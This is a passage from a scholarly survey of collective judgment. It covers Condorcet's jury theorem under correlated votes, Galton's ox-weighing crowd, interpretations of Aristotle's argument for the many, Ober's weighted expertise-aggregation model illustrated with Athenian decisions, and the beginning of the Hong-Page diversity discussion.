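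Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that majority judgment can still be reliable when votes are somewhat correlated. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) states his result as a guarantee that the majority is right with probability at least d²/(d² + σ²). Here *d* is how far the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the total, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, a measure of how much it fluctuates. Correlation increases σ² and so lowers the guaranteed probability. If *p*, each voter's probability of being right, is 0.6 and every pair of votes has a correlation of just 0.01, the guaranteed probability stays below 81% however many people vote.

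This is only a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher. Arrhenius and Markström point out that negative correlations, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong, are better for the group's accuracy than independence. They imagine a group in which exactly a bare majority is right every time, though not always the same people. In a group of eleven, the majority would always be right even though each member was right only six times in eleven.

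In 1989, Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced another model of dependence, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses his own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to translate this model into correlations. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². When voters copy the leader a quarter of the time, the correlation is therefore only about 0.06.

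But the effect on a large crowd is severe. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time, and each voter copies the leader 25% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying him and judging correctly, which happens 45% of the time (0.75 × 0.6). That is below one half, so a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is wrong. When he is right, each voter is right 70% of the time and the crowd will almost certainly be right. A million people are then no more accurate than any one of them. Karge's general limit on a leader's influence implies that at *p* = 0.6 voters must copy him less than one time in six if a growing crowd is to approach certainty. This gives a precise form to Plato's worry about the uproar of the assembly, since the crowd can lose its whole advantage even when its members judge for themselves three-quarters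 of the time.

### Where the theorem departs from Aristotle

Modern writers often introduce the jury theorem with Aristotle's shared feast, but the theorem describes a different way of pooling judgments. Aristotle's spectators each judge a part of the play, while Condorcet's voters all answer the same whole question and need not differ in experience or skills. Arrhenius and Markström quote Aristotle's passage and note that the basic theorem leaves out the benefits of variety, because it treats everyone's competence as fixed and equal.

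On Aristotle's account, twenty lookouts at the same rail add little to one another. On Condorcet's, they could be very useful for deciding whether a faint light is red or green, provided that each misreads it for his own reasons, such as tired eyes or a lapse of attention. If fog changed the colour for all of them, they would be useless. Variety matters to the theorem only indirectly, because people with different training and sources of information are less likely to make the same mistake. A crowd without variety would do equally well if its errors were independent for some other reason.

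The theorem also does not require voters to meet, whereas Aristotle says that the many are better when they come together. This makes the theorem easier to apply to a modern election and harder to use as an interpretation of Aristotle. But it requires more of individuals, since each voter, or at least the average voter, must be right more often than wrong about the whole question. Aristotle's spectator may understand only the music and have no idea whether the whole tragedy deserves the prize. Condorcet's result gives no reason to trust an audience of such people, though a good way of combining what they know about the parts might still produce a sound verdict.

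### Galton's ox

In 1907 the English statistician Francis Galton published evidence about a real crowd in *Nature*. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. Galton borrowed the tickets, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible and put the other 787 in order. The middle guess, or median, was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 pounds. Half the guesses fell between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds.

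Galton had expected less from popular judgment. He suggested that the average competitor was probably about as fit to judge the weight of an ox as the average voter was to judge most political questions. This comparison is too favorable to voters, because some competitors were butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living, the entry fee discouraged joke guesses, nobody made speeches to sway the guesses, and everyone could see the ox. Roughly one competitor in ten came at least as close as the median, so the crowd did not beat all its members, though no one could have known beforehand which of them to trust.

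Galton chose the median because he thought that the wilder a guess was, the more it would influence a plain average. A single guess of 100,000 pounds would have raised the average by about 125 pounds but barely moved the median. There were no such guesses in this case, and the average, which he calculated later, was 1,197 pounds, one pound from the true weight.

Averaging estimates differs from voting because it uses the size of people's errors as well as their direction. Suppose three people guess that the ox weighs 1,100, 1,150 and 1,350 pounds. Their average is 1,200, which is very close to the true weight. But if they vote on whether the ox weighs more than 1,190 pounds, two of the three say no and the majority is wrong. The one large overestimate balances the two smaller underestimates in the average, but it counts as only one vote. Condorcet's majority needs enough individuals to be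 right, whereas an average can be good even if nobody is close, as long as the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel.

Neither method removes an error that everyone shares. If a thick coat makes the ox look fifty pounds heavier to everyone, the average will be about fifty pounds too high whether ten people guess or ten thousand. Averaging requires answers that lie on a scale. An assembly could average its members' estimates of what a war would cost, but it would still have to vote on whether to fight.

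## What kind of pooling Aristotle meant: the dispute since 1992

Aristotle says only that the many "come together". He names no method for combining their judgments, such as Condorcet's counting of votes or Galton's use of the middle guess. Scholars disagree about what Aristotle thought happened when the many came together, and the dispute has grown since the early 1990s, as political theorists became interested in public discussion as a source of good decisions.

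Some readers doubt that there is a serious argument to interpret. Cammack (2013) reports in *Aristotle on the Virtue of the Multitude* that John Bookman dismissed it as weak in 1992. Followers of the philosopher Leo Strauss, among them Thomas Lindsay in the same year, took Aristotle's comparisons to an unlikely dinner and a monstrous many-limbed man as signs that he was being ironic. But Cammack lists seven later passages of the *Politics* where the argument returns, which suggests that Aristotle meant it seriously. He uses it in III.13 to answer the rich and the good, and in III.15 to answer the supporters of kingship.

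### Discussion among people who know different things

Jeremy Waldron made the passage famous among political theorists with his 1995 article, *The Wisdom of the Multitude*. He imagined the Athenian assembly debating whether to invade Sicily. One citizen knows something about the coastline, another about the Sicilians' forces and another about what such expeditions cost. By speaking, they give the assembly a fuller view of the arguments on each side than any of them had before. In a passage that Hatzistavrou quotes, Waldron adds that citizens' ethical views also clarify one another, and that questioning and criticism can produce a better position than any that anyone brought to the meeting.

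The best evidence for this reading comes from other parts of the *Politics*. In Book I Aristotle says that speech lets human beings make clear to one another what is just and unjust. In IV.14 he says that people deliberate better when they all deliberate in common. *Aristote et les conditions épistémiques de la démocratie* (Guyomarc'h 2022) takes this as an advantage of democracy over oligarchy. However, Aristotle is recommending there that the people and the notables deliberate together. That supports mixing the many with their betters, as in the comparison with impure food, but not the claim that the many can do better without them.

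In *Aristotle's multitude*, a book chapter revised from the article, Waldron (1999) said that he meant to exaggerate the importance of the passage, perhaps far beyond Aristotle's intentions, because it helped clarify other passages.

Wilson (2011), in *Deliberation, Democracy, and the Rule of Reason in Aristotle's Politics*, starts from a different problem. Theorists call whole regimes more or less deliberative, but individuals and small groups do the deliberating. Wilson calls the connection between the two "deliberative integration". He argues that Aristotle judges regimes by how reliably they act on excellent common deliberation, and he reads III.11 as showing that democracies may integrate their citizens' deliberations best. This version could be easier to defend than Waldron's, because a regime might use councils, elections and audits, as well as one great debate, to integrate what its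 citizens think.

Both versions face the difficulty that excellent men can deliberate too. Girard (2019), in *La sagesse de la multitude*, stresses that Aristotle compares the many with the few best as a group, not just with each of them separately. Thirty wise men could probably question one another more thoroughly than six thousand citizens could. Waldron and Wilson can prefer the six thousand only if they add that the larger body knows relevant things that the thirty do not. The advantage of the many then comes from the variety of what they know, and discussion only spreads that knowledge among them.

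Cammack objects that discussion does not fit the tasks Aristotle mentions. He gives the many elections, audits and court cases, and as far as anyone knows, the people who decided these matters voted without discussing them first. Aristotle reports in Book II that most lawgivers forbid jurors to confer. Cammack also appeals to Aristotle's worry that the argument would apply to animals. She concludes that speech cannot be part of the argument, because animals cannot speak.

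The point about juries is strong. If the many had to confer before they could judge well, Aristotle's argument would not cover juries, which are among the bodies he most wanted to defend. The point about animals is weaker, because he mentions them to show that the claim cannot hold for every multitude. If people need speech to combine what they know, that is one reason the claim does not hold for a herd. In III.15 he also applies the argument to assemblies that deliberate, and at Athens those assemblies listened to speeches, though most of the audience did not speak.

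Waldron's example is awkward for his reading, because the Athenians did debate invading Sicily, in 415 BC. Thucydides says that most of them did not know how large the island was. The general Nicias tried to put them off by describing the enormous force they would need, but they voted for it eagerly. Those who disagreed kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. The assembly did learn from the debate what the invasion would require, but the expedition still ended with the loss of the fleet and the army.

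### The words for the feast

The dispute about variety and quantity is about how to interpret a few Greek words. In III.11 Aristotle calls the better dinners *sumphorēta*, literally "brought together", and contrasts them with dinners *ek mias dapanēs*, "from one expense". In III.15 he contrasts a feast that is *sumphorētos* with one that is "single and simple" (*mias kai haplēs*). Some readers picture a potluck, a meal to which each guest brings a dish. They stress "brought together" and take "simple" to mean the opposite of varied. Others stress "expense" and think the shared feast is better because more people pay for it.

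Lane (2013), in *Claims to Rule*, and Cammack both defended the second view. Cammack argues there is no evidence of potlucks in ancient Greece. The guests would have been men bringing food their wives or slaves had cooked, which is a poor image of citizens contributing their own judgments. A potluck would have offered little variety, since the ordinary diet was mostly bread, oil, garlic, figs and greens. A respectable host also would not have asked his guests to supply the food. She adds that the standard Greek dictionary's only evidence for defining *sumphorētos* as a "picnic" is Aristotle's two sentences.

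The historical claim goes too far. In the *Memorabilia*, his recollections of Socrates, Xenophon describes dinners to which some guests brought a little meat or fish and others a lot. Socrates would tell the slave to put the small contributions into the common stock or share them out among everyone. The story shows that a Greek reader could have pictured such a meal, though it cannot settle what Aristotle's word means, because Xenophon does not use it.

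Cammack thinks Aristotle had public banquets in mind instead. *Hestiasis*, the word for "feast" in III.15, also meant the dinner that a rich Athenian gave his tribe at a major festival, as a public duty. By Aristotle's time the Athenians had begun to share some of these duties. Panels of taxpayers paid the war tax jointly from 378/7 BC, and similar panels paid for warships from 358. A panel of moderately rich men could outspend one very rich man, buy more animals and serve more meat. This would have pleased poor citizens, who lived mainly on grain.

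Cammack admits that no direct evidence shows a panel paying for a feast, and Mogens Herman Hansen thinks single sponsors always did. Cammack also points out that Aristotle uses the verb *chorēgein*, which means to sponsor a chorus or other public event. But in Aristotle's Greek the verb goes with the dinners "from one expense", so it makes the rich man's dinner sound like a public duty and doesn't show how the many supplied theirs.

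Lane takes "simple" in III.15 to describe who pays for the feast, not the food. The Greek allows this, but "expense" does not appear in that sentence, so "simple" more naturally describes the feast itself. Hatzistavrou thinks we cannot decide between the two readings from the words alone.

Christopher Bobonich (2015) objected to the appeal to expense on the more basic ground that spending more does not make a meal better. Total expense also does not measure how much is spent on each person. A banquet for a thousand people at one drachma each costs twice as much as a dinner for fifty at ten drachmas each, but the fifty will eat better.

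Hatzistavrou tries to repair the expense reading by supposing that both meals have the same number of diners. More money then buys more food, which allows second helpings and protects the dinner against accidents. The political equivalent of second helpings would be considering more reasons for and against a policy. But extra reasons are different reasons, so this benefit depends on variety. Only the protection against accidents is a benefit of quantity, since people who all consider the same reasons are less likely to overlook one of them.

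The protection can be considerable. If each of ten people independently has a one-in-five chance of forgetting a known objection, all ten will forget it only about once in ten million times. But if they vote in silence and only one person remembers it, he changes only his own vote. He has to be able to speak to remind the others, so even the quantity reading works better with some discussion.

Aristotle's remark that different people judge different parts of a play is better evidence for variety than anything he says about the feast. Lane accepts that it suggests different judgments, but replies that each spectator still judges the whole play and that the audience's verdict adds these judgments up. Hatzistavrou points out that this conflates what people notice with how they combine their judgments. People may notice different things whether they combine their judgments by voting or by talking.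 Lane could therefore be right that Aristotle has votes in mind and still be wrong about the feast.

In his 2020 book, Jean-Marc Narbonne appeals to both quantity and variety. As Guyomarc'h explains his view, the many add both more people and different contributions. This fits the feast analogy well, since guests who bring more kinds of food usually bring more food.

### Character, soldiers and equality

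All these readings treat the many mainly as a source of information, but Aristotle says they contribute character as well as intelligence. Cammack therefore argues that they pool courage, justice, moderation and good sense rather than knowledge. She notes that the word Aristotle uses to call the many "better" is a moral one. She also suggests that the man with many feet and hands may be a line of hoplites, the heavy infantry whose strength lay in fighting as one. An ordinary citizen too awed to accuse a general of treason to his face might likewise find the courage in a crowd to condemn him.

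Cammack explains how virtue could add up by arguing that company strengthens it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that good activity is hard to keep up alone and easier with others, and that good friends improve by correcting one another. Rivalry and fear of shame can have the same effect. Each citizen at a meeting therefore has more courage or justice than he would at home, and a vote adds these larger shares together.

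This reading is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's clause about the audience of a play, which has no verb and says only "some a certain part, others another, and everyone the whole". Cammack suggests that the missing verb means "supply", so that the spectators contribute parts of virtue instead of judging parts of the play. Hatzistavrou replies that a reader would naturally carry over "judge" from the clause just before, not look for a verb several lines earlier. He has the better case, since Cammack herself thinks that "judge" fits the syntax best among the verbs that translators usually add.

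Company also does not always strengthen virtue. In Xenophon's story, the guests who had brought the most food spent less on it once they had to share it. The Athenians who opposed the Sicilian expedition might have been braver with secret ballots. Jurors did have secret ballots, so their neighbours could not see whether they had voted honourably. Cammack accepts that people must already be fairly virtuous, and must value virtue in others, before acting together can improve them. Her reading explains why Aristotle mentions character, but it makes his conclusion depend on what a particular crowd admires.

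Cherry (2015), in *Aristotle's "Certain Kind of Multitude"*, argues that ordinary citizens get their share of virtue from military service, and that their share of practical wisdom is *sunesis*, usually translated "understanding" or "good judgment". In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, practical wisdom is for giving orders, while *sunesis* is only for judging what others say about practical matters. *Sunesis* would suit citizens who elect and audit generals but do not command armies. Cherry's reading also fits a remark in Book IV of the *Politics*, cited by Guyomarc'h, that deliberation is the work of political *sunesis*.

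But in III.11 Aristotle writes *phronēsis*, not *sunesis*, and cites Solon's constitution as an example. Solon let even the lowest property class take part in elections and audits, and most of its members could not afford a hoplite's armour. *Aristotle's Many Multitudes And Their Powers* argues that the chapter concerns different multitudes at different points. The first forms a polity, while the second only moderates the power of others. This removes the conflict, but Aristotle says that his first argument helps answer the question about Solon's multitude, so the two groups cannot be very different.

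Melissa Schwartzberg's 2016 article is titled *Aristotle and the Judgment of the Many: Equality, not Collective Quality*. Aristotle's view that equal citizens should take turns ruling supports an argument from equality. In *Aristotle on Citizenship as Sharing (Koinōnein) in the Political Community*, Poddighe similarly argues that citizenship has no degrees. A person either belongs to the political community, and so shares in ruling through its collective bodies, or does not.

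Equality may well explain why Aristotle wants every citizen to have some share in power, but not why he opens III.11 by asking whether the many are *better* than the few. In III.12 he says that claims to power should be in proportion to what people contribute, so a multitude that contributed less excellence than the few would have a weaker claim. The feast analogy does not require equality either, since a dinner can benefit from both a poor man's figs and a richer man's lamb.

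### Experience without understanding

Hatzistavrou gives the most detailed account of how ordinary people could judge better than the best man and still be his inferiors. The account rests on the contrast between the best man's understanding and the experience of the many. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, and that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do better.

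On this account, the best citizens know what causes constitutions to collapse and how each law helps preserve their own. By contrast, a man who has worked in army supply for years may have learned from others how to prepare a campaign without being able to explain why they do it that way. Citizens brought up under good laws may notice that a proposed tax resembles an earlier, fair one, though they cannot say what made that one fair. Aristotle thinks knowing particulars matters more for action than knowing general truths. Hatzistavrou infers that the many, who know more particulars between them, have more of the excellence that gives a claim to rule.

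His example of a war policy shows how much this depends on his four conditions. Suppose that 300 citizens vote on whether to attack a neighbouring city, and that the attack would fail. A hundred are soldiers, who know that the army is in good order, which favours war. A hundred train and equip recruits, and know that no reinforcements will be ready in time. A hundred trade with the neighbour and have seen that it has hired mercenaries. The best man knows that the army is in good order, but he is counting on reinforcements and has not heard about the mercenaries, so he favours war. If the citizens vote on what they know, they reject the war by 200 to 100 and do better than he does.

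| Condition dropped | What changes | For war | Against war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 | 200 |
| Someone judges each part better than the best man | The traders last visited before the mercenaries arrived and know no more than he does | 200 | 100 |
| People vote on the part they judge best | The trainers ignore the lack of recruits and go by the neighbour's old reputation for weakness | 200 | 100 |
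| Between them they cover every part | The city has no traders, and another hundred soldiers vote instead | 200 | 100 |
| They want what is good for the city | The trainers also sell armour and vote for war because they want the orders | 200 | 100 |

In every case a change in one group is enough to reverse the result. Hatzistavrou offers two reasons why Aristotle might have expected people to vote on what they know: they may do so naturally, or their share of practical wisdom may let them recognize what they are not competent to judge. The Sicilian debate is evidence against both, unless the Athenians were the wrong kind of multitude. Hatzistavrou supports the condition about good intentions by pointing out that a polity, as Aristotle defines it, aims at the common good, but this definition doesn't show whether any real city is a polity.

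If this multitude consists of armed citizens, as he holds, another condition is harder to meet, because people with more in common are likely to cover fewer parts of a policy between them. Soldiers might know their own city's army very well and hardly anything about its neighbour's.

The vote can also go wrong when all four conditions hold, as in the earlier example of the nine spectators. Suppose that the reinforcements *will* be ready, but the mercenaries are so numerous that the attack would fail anyway. The soldiers and the trainers judge their own parts correctly and vote for war, which wins by 200 to 100. How much each part counts depends on how many citizens know about it, not on how much it matters. In a note, Hatzistavrou mentions that either the whole assembly or a smaller council of excellent citizens might settle how much each part matters. If the council did it, the few best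 would again make a large part of the decision.

Discussion would help here, because a trader who described the mercenaries could change the soldiers' minds. Hatzistavrou thinks Aristotle had voting in mind instead, for two reasons. First, Aristotle says that the many are better "not individually but collectively", so the meeting cannot make each of them the best man's equal. Waldron seems to require something close to that equality, since he expects most citizens to end up holding the improved view and being able to defend it. Second, Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that people with understanding can teach, while people with only experience cannot. Citizens who cannot explain their own judgments would be poor at the kind of debate Waldron describes.

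These are good reasons to doubt that Aristotle expected the assembly to produce a shared theory, but they do not rule out simpler kinds of discussion. The trader can say that he saw two thousand mercenaries without having a political theory, and a soldier who believes him learns a fact without becoming wise. Hatzistavrou allows for talk among friends and speeches by experts before the vote, as long as citizens rely mainly on their own experience. But in the last version of the example, the soldiers and trainers vote for a disastrous war because they rely on their own experience.

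### Voting, discussion and who does the weighing

Aristotle's philosophical method offers another model of pooling. Before giving his view on a question, he often collects *endoxa*, the opinions held by most people or by the wise. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that everyone has something of his own to contribute to the truth, and in the *Metaphysics* that small contributions together amount to something large. Waldron suggested that an assembly might work similarly, and Narbonne uses these passages to explain why ordinary people's opinions are worth pooling.

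Guyomarc'h accepts that they show why most people have something to contribute. But he points out that opinions become a science only after a philosopher examines them, keeps what is sound and settles the conflicts. The comparison therefore cannot support Aristotle's boldest claim, that the many may surpass the best, because it leaves the final judgment to an expert. Risse adds that Aristotle does not think every opinion is worth considering, even as a starting point.

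Aristotle's text rules out some answers. He cannot mean that meeting makes every citizen wise, since he says that the many are better only collectively. He cannot mean that they all contribute exactly the same thing, because the members of his audience judge different parts of a play. He also cannot mean that the many must always talk before they judge, because he defends juries whose members were not allowed to confer.

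Aristotle does not say whether citizens should talk when they can, and he may have had no single method in mind. He applies the same argument to Greek juries, which listened to the two sides and voted in silence, and to assemblies, where any citizen could come forward with advice. Josiah Ober has proposed a "middle way" between counting independent guesses and deliberating. On any of these readings, the citizens' different kinds of experience can help the city only if its procedures give each kind the right weight, and Aristotle describes no such procedure.

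## Ober's model of pooled expertise, 2013

Josiah Ober, who studies Athenian democracy at Stanford University, has proposed a procedure that would supply the missing weights. Ober (2013), in *Democracy's Wisdom*, calls it "relevant expertise aggregation". Citizens hear arguments before they decide, as in a deliberative assembly, but they reach the decision by voting, as in a Condorcet jury. They base their votes on the reputations and arguments of people who know particular parts of the issue. The procedure has five steps:

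1. List the options and split the issue into parts.
2. Give each part a weight according to how much it matters.
3. Hear experts on each part.
4. Vote on how the options compare on each part.
5. Multiply each option's score on a part by that part's weight, and add up the results.

Weighting the parts separately would have helped the 300 citizens in the earlier example, whose soldiers and trainers outvoted the traders who knew about the mercenaries. Under Ober's procedure, all 300 would hear the traders and vote on the enemy's strength as a separate part. If that part had a weight of three and the other two parts one each, the attack would lose three to two.

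### Three sets of tragedies

Ober illustrates the arithmetic with a drama contest. At the main Athenian festival each competing poet put on three tragedies, so the judges compared sets of plays. In the *Poetics* Aristotle ranks six parts of tragedy by importance: plot, character, thought, diction, song and spectacle. Ober weights them 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the three sets in his example score 59, 56 and 53 points.

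These totals fit a scale on which the best set on each part earns three points, the second two and the third one. Several rankings would produce them, including these:

| Part | Weight | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Character | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Thought | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Diction | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Song | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Spectacle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 59 | 56 | 53 |

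Set A wins although it is best only on plot, while B is best on three parts. The result depends heavily on the weights. With the same rankings and different weights, any of the three sets can win:

| Weights, from plot to spectacle | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 59 | 56 | 53 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9, 8, 7, 3, 2, 1 | 62 | 64 | 54 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 54 | 54 | 60 |

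The third row is the most troubling because its weights keep Aristotle's order of importance, yet B beats A. Aristotle gives only the order, so two critics who agree with him completely could still award the prize to different poets. Only a set that is best on every part is sure to win under any weights, and in that case the weights are unnecessary.

A's lead over B also depended on the presence of C, which came last. If C's poet withdraws, A and B tie, because A is better on plot, diction and spectacle, which have a combined weight of 14, and B is better on the other three parts, which also add up to 14. This is a known weakness of scoring by rank, a method usually named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Voters could avoid it by giving each set a mark out of ten, which would also record how much better one plot was than another, but a voter who wanted B to win could then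 give A zero for everything.

Adding scores also assumes that strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. That may be true of song and spectacle, but a naval plan with excellent ships and no rowers is worthless. A part can be good in itself but bad for the whole, like the oversized foot that Aristotle's painter rejects. An assembly could partly deal with this by requiring a minimum score on every part.

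### From infallible experts to an assembly

In the simplest version of Ober's model, a different expert judges each part, such as plot or song, and always ranks it correctly. If the weights are right and the parts add up, the total must be right too. This shows how specialists could together outdo a critic who is very good at everything but not the best at anything. It doesn't yet show anything about ordinary people, because this version includes only experts.

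Ober next has 500 citizens listen to expert testimony on each part and then vote. He requires the voters to be only minimally competent. Suppose two experts disagree about the plots, and each citizen, judging independently, has a 55% chance of siding with the better expert. By the arithmetic of the jury theorem, a majority of about 500 such citizens will side with the better expert roughly 99% of the time. But if the worse expert is the better speaker, and each citizen's chance falls to 45%, the majority will be right only about 1% of the time. So although the citizens no longer need to know much about plots, they do need to be slightly better than chance at identifying the better expert.

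In the third version a council chooses the parts and the options, and a much larger assembly then votes, since several thousand people could hardly divide up a complicated issue in a single meeting. Ober thinks his model improves on a standard Condorcet jury here, because the citizens can set their own agenda and still decide in time. A Condorcet jury needs someone else to give it a question and the possible answers.

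Ober had already argued in his 2008 book *Democracy and Knowledge* that Athens owed much of its success to the way it organised what its citizens knew. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, describes the Council of 500 as an important example in that book. The reformer Cleisthenes drew its members from newly mixed tribes, so men with different knowledge and experience worked together for a year and then went home with new contacts. Such a council would have a good chance of knowing whom to ask about ships or Persia.

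### The decision to fight at sea

Ober applies his model to Athens in 481 BC, when the Persian king Xerxes was preparing to invade Greece. The historian Herodotus, writing about half a century later, says the Athenians consulted the oracle at Delphi, received a frightening reply, and asked again. The second reply promised that a "wooden wall" would survive and added that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy women's sons.

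Some of the older men took the wooden wall to be the old thorn fence around the Acropolis, the city's citadel. Others thought it meant the fleet, but the professional interpreters of oracles believed that the line about Salamis foretold a defeat at sea. They advised the Athenians to settle in another country. The politician Themistocles replied that the god would have called the island cruel, not divine, if Athenians were going to die there. The assembly preferred his interpretation and decided to fight the Persians at sea. In 480 BC the Greek fleet won a decisive victory at Salamis.

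Ober's account of this decision combines what ancient sources report with what he infers from Athenian institutions.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Speakers with rival views addressed the assembly | Herodotus reports it |
| The assembly chose to fight at sea | Herodotus reports it |
| The council prepared the decision | Likely from normal Athenian practice, though Herodotus does not mention the council here. An inscription found at Troezen names both council and people, but it dates from the third century BC and historians dispute whether it copies a real decree |
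| The council divided the issue into parts | Conjecture |
| Citizens judged experts on each part | Partly attested for the meaning of the oracle, conjecture for military matters |
| Citizens weighted the parts and combined their judgments | Conjecture |

It is very unlikely that anyone added up weighted scores. Schwartzberg explains in a paper on Greek voting that even after formal counts existed, officials often judged a vote by their overall impression of it. Ober's model could still loosely describe the decision if each citizen weighed the parts in his own head and then raised his hand once. But then the example would no longer test the features that set Ober's procedure apart from an ordinary debate followed by a vote.

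The victory is weak evidence for the procedure. Athens had the same council and assembly in 415 BC, when it decided to invade Sicily. In 481 the Athenians also had an unusually able adviser, Themistocles, and a large new fleet, built with silver from their mines after he persuaded them not to share the money out. They might have made the same choice if he had been their king. Schwartzberg thinks that defenders of the wisdom of the many should now test their models empirically. A fair historical test would compare many decisions, including bad ones, and establish how the Athenians made each one.

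### Judging the experts

In the debate over the oracle, the professional interpreters advised against fighting at sea, but the assembly of laymen followed the politician Themistocles instead. If expertise is a matter of professional standing, the assembly rejected it on this part of the issue. Ober can reply that voters should consider arguments as well as reputations, and that Themistocles had the better argument. His argument relied on the difference between "divine" and "cruel", which any Greek speaker could see.

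Plato would have thought that the Athenians had just been lucky. In his *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a fraud, since the test would be to question them about health and disease. Aristotle raises a similar objection in III.11, that physicians should answer only to physicians. Ober's procedure doesn't require citizens to judge technical questions themselves, but they still have to choose which experts to trust.

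Laymen have some evidence that Socrates leaves out. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed several kinds in 2001: how the experts argue with one another, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties say of their competence, whether they have something to gain, and how often they have been right. Past results are the most useful, provided a layman can recognise them. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. Few people can check the calculation, but everyone can see whether the sky goes dark. Laymen can also check the record of a pilot who has brought fifty ships safely into harbour. They have more difficulty assessing an adviser on a kind of war the city has never fought, or on a policy whose effects will appear in thirty years.

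Herodotus also describes the Athenians judging an adviser badly. In 499 BC Aristagoras, the ruler of the Greek city of Miletus, sought allies for a revolt against Persia. He told the Spartan king Cleomenes that the Persians were easy to beat. Cleomenes asked how far their capital was from the sea, and when Aristagoras said it was a three months' journey, the king told him to leave Sparta. Aristagoras then went to Athens, where the assembly voted to send twenty ships. Herodotus remarks that it seems easier to deceive many people than one. In his account, no Athenian asked how far away the Persian capital was, though asking required no military expertise.

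Collusion makes the task harder still. If the experts on plot agree beforehand to give false testimony, the citizens see no disagreement that might have warned them, and they take the experts' agreement as confirmation. If these experts persuade the citizens that B has the best plot and A the worst, A's total in the table of rankings falls from 59 to 43 and B's rises from 56 to 72. Splitting the issue into parts stops the experts on plot from corrupting the judgment of character or song, but they can still change the winner by controlling one heavily weighted part.

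The best protection is to hear experts who have reasons to expose one another. Reputation gives them such a reason, at least where their mistakes eventually come to light. Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb (2021), in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, examine a related problem, in which someone who cannot do a task must choose between two biased and imperfectly informed experts. They find that adding a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and that the person choosing does better with two experts who share a bias than with two who have opposite biases. The second finding counts against assuming that one speaker from each side is always best. But the experts in their model compete for the task, and collusion removes that competition.

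*Démocratie, expertise et délibération* points out that if the only objection to expert rule is that nobody can identify the experts, the objection is practical and would disappear once somebody could. Even if citizens can identify the experts reliably, Ober's model partly avoids this difficulty because each expert is an authority on only one part of the issue. The best judge of ships may know nothing about Sparta's reliability, so recognising his expertise gives no reason to let him decide the whole issue. This argument would be much weaker against a single adviser who was the best on every part.

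### Who sets the weights, and whether Aristotle would agree

Even with perfect experts on every part, someone must decide how much each part matters. In the drama example, Aristotle ranks the parts, and he was not one of the many. If a panel of wise men chooses the weights, it has a large share in the decision. If the assembly chooses them, ordinary citizens need to understand the whole issue, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. Citizens who already know which option they want can also argue for whatever weights would make it win.

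In Ober's third version, the council controls the parts and the options, which affects the result before anyone assigns weights. A council whose members serve for a year and come from every district is harder for one faction to capture than a permanent committee. Ober also limits the model to matters of common interest, where people want broadly the same result. Otherwise a disagreement about weights may really be about whose interests count, which expert testimony cannot settle. For example, farmers outside the walls may give more weight to saving the crops than craftsmen inside them do.

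Aristotle did consider a kind of weighted voting, but he weighted people by their property. In *Aristotle's Social Choice*, Tangian (2026) credits him with a mathematical model of it for democracies, oligarchies and mixed states. In Book VI of the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines ten rich men and twenty poor men who disagree about a proposal. Six of the rich and five of the poor vote one way, and four of the rich and fifteen of the poor vote the other. He suggests that the side with more total property should win. If each rich man owns twice as much as each poor man, the second side wins by 23 to 17. Aristotle offers this as a compromise between rich and poor over what is fair, and does not discuss there which side knows more.

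Ober's model most resembles Aristotle's example of the theatre audience, but it adds the weights, the testimony and the separate votes. Aristotle's spectators each judge a part for themselves, whereas Ober's 500 citizens all vote on every part and rely on experts for much of what they know. This makes them more like the impure food in Aristotle's analogy than the contributors to his shared feast. As Schwartzberg reports, Bernard Manin and others have noted that Aristotle does not use the usual Greek word for deliberating in his passage on the many, which makes testimony and debate harder to find there.

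Thirty of the best citizens could also follow Ober's procedure by dividing up an issue, hearing the same experts and voting on each part. Ober would then need to show that 500 ordinary citizens choose experts better than those thirty do. The larger group probably knows more potential experts and is harder to bribe, and its members' independent mistakes are more likely to cancel out. But if the thirty are much better at noticing a bad argument, as Cleomenes was, they may still choose better.

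## Diversity, discussion and the case for rule by the knowledgeable, 2004 to 2026

Ober's model does not settle whether 500 ordinary citizens would judge better than thirty of the best. The thirty would clearly have the advantage if a group were only as good as its average member. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe conditions under which a group can be much better than its average member. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either the twenty with the highest scores or twenty picked at random. They argue that the random twenty may be better at solving a hard problem.

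### A random group against a group of the best

In Hong and Page's model, a problem solver starts from some solution, looks at a few alternatives, moves to any that is better and stops when she can't see an improvement. Someone who looks at different alternatives may be able to carry on from there. A group therefore gets stuck only where all its members get stuck.

In a small example adapted from Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), there are four plans, and each of three people can improve some of them.

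| Starting plan | Value | Ann stops at | Bob stops at | Cat stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | B | A | B |
| B | 50 | B | C | B |
| C | 75 | D | C | C |
| D | 100 | D | D | D |

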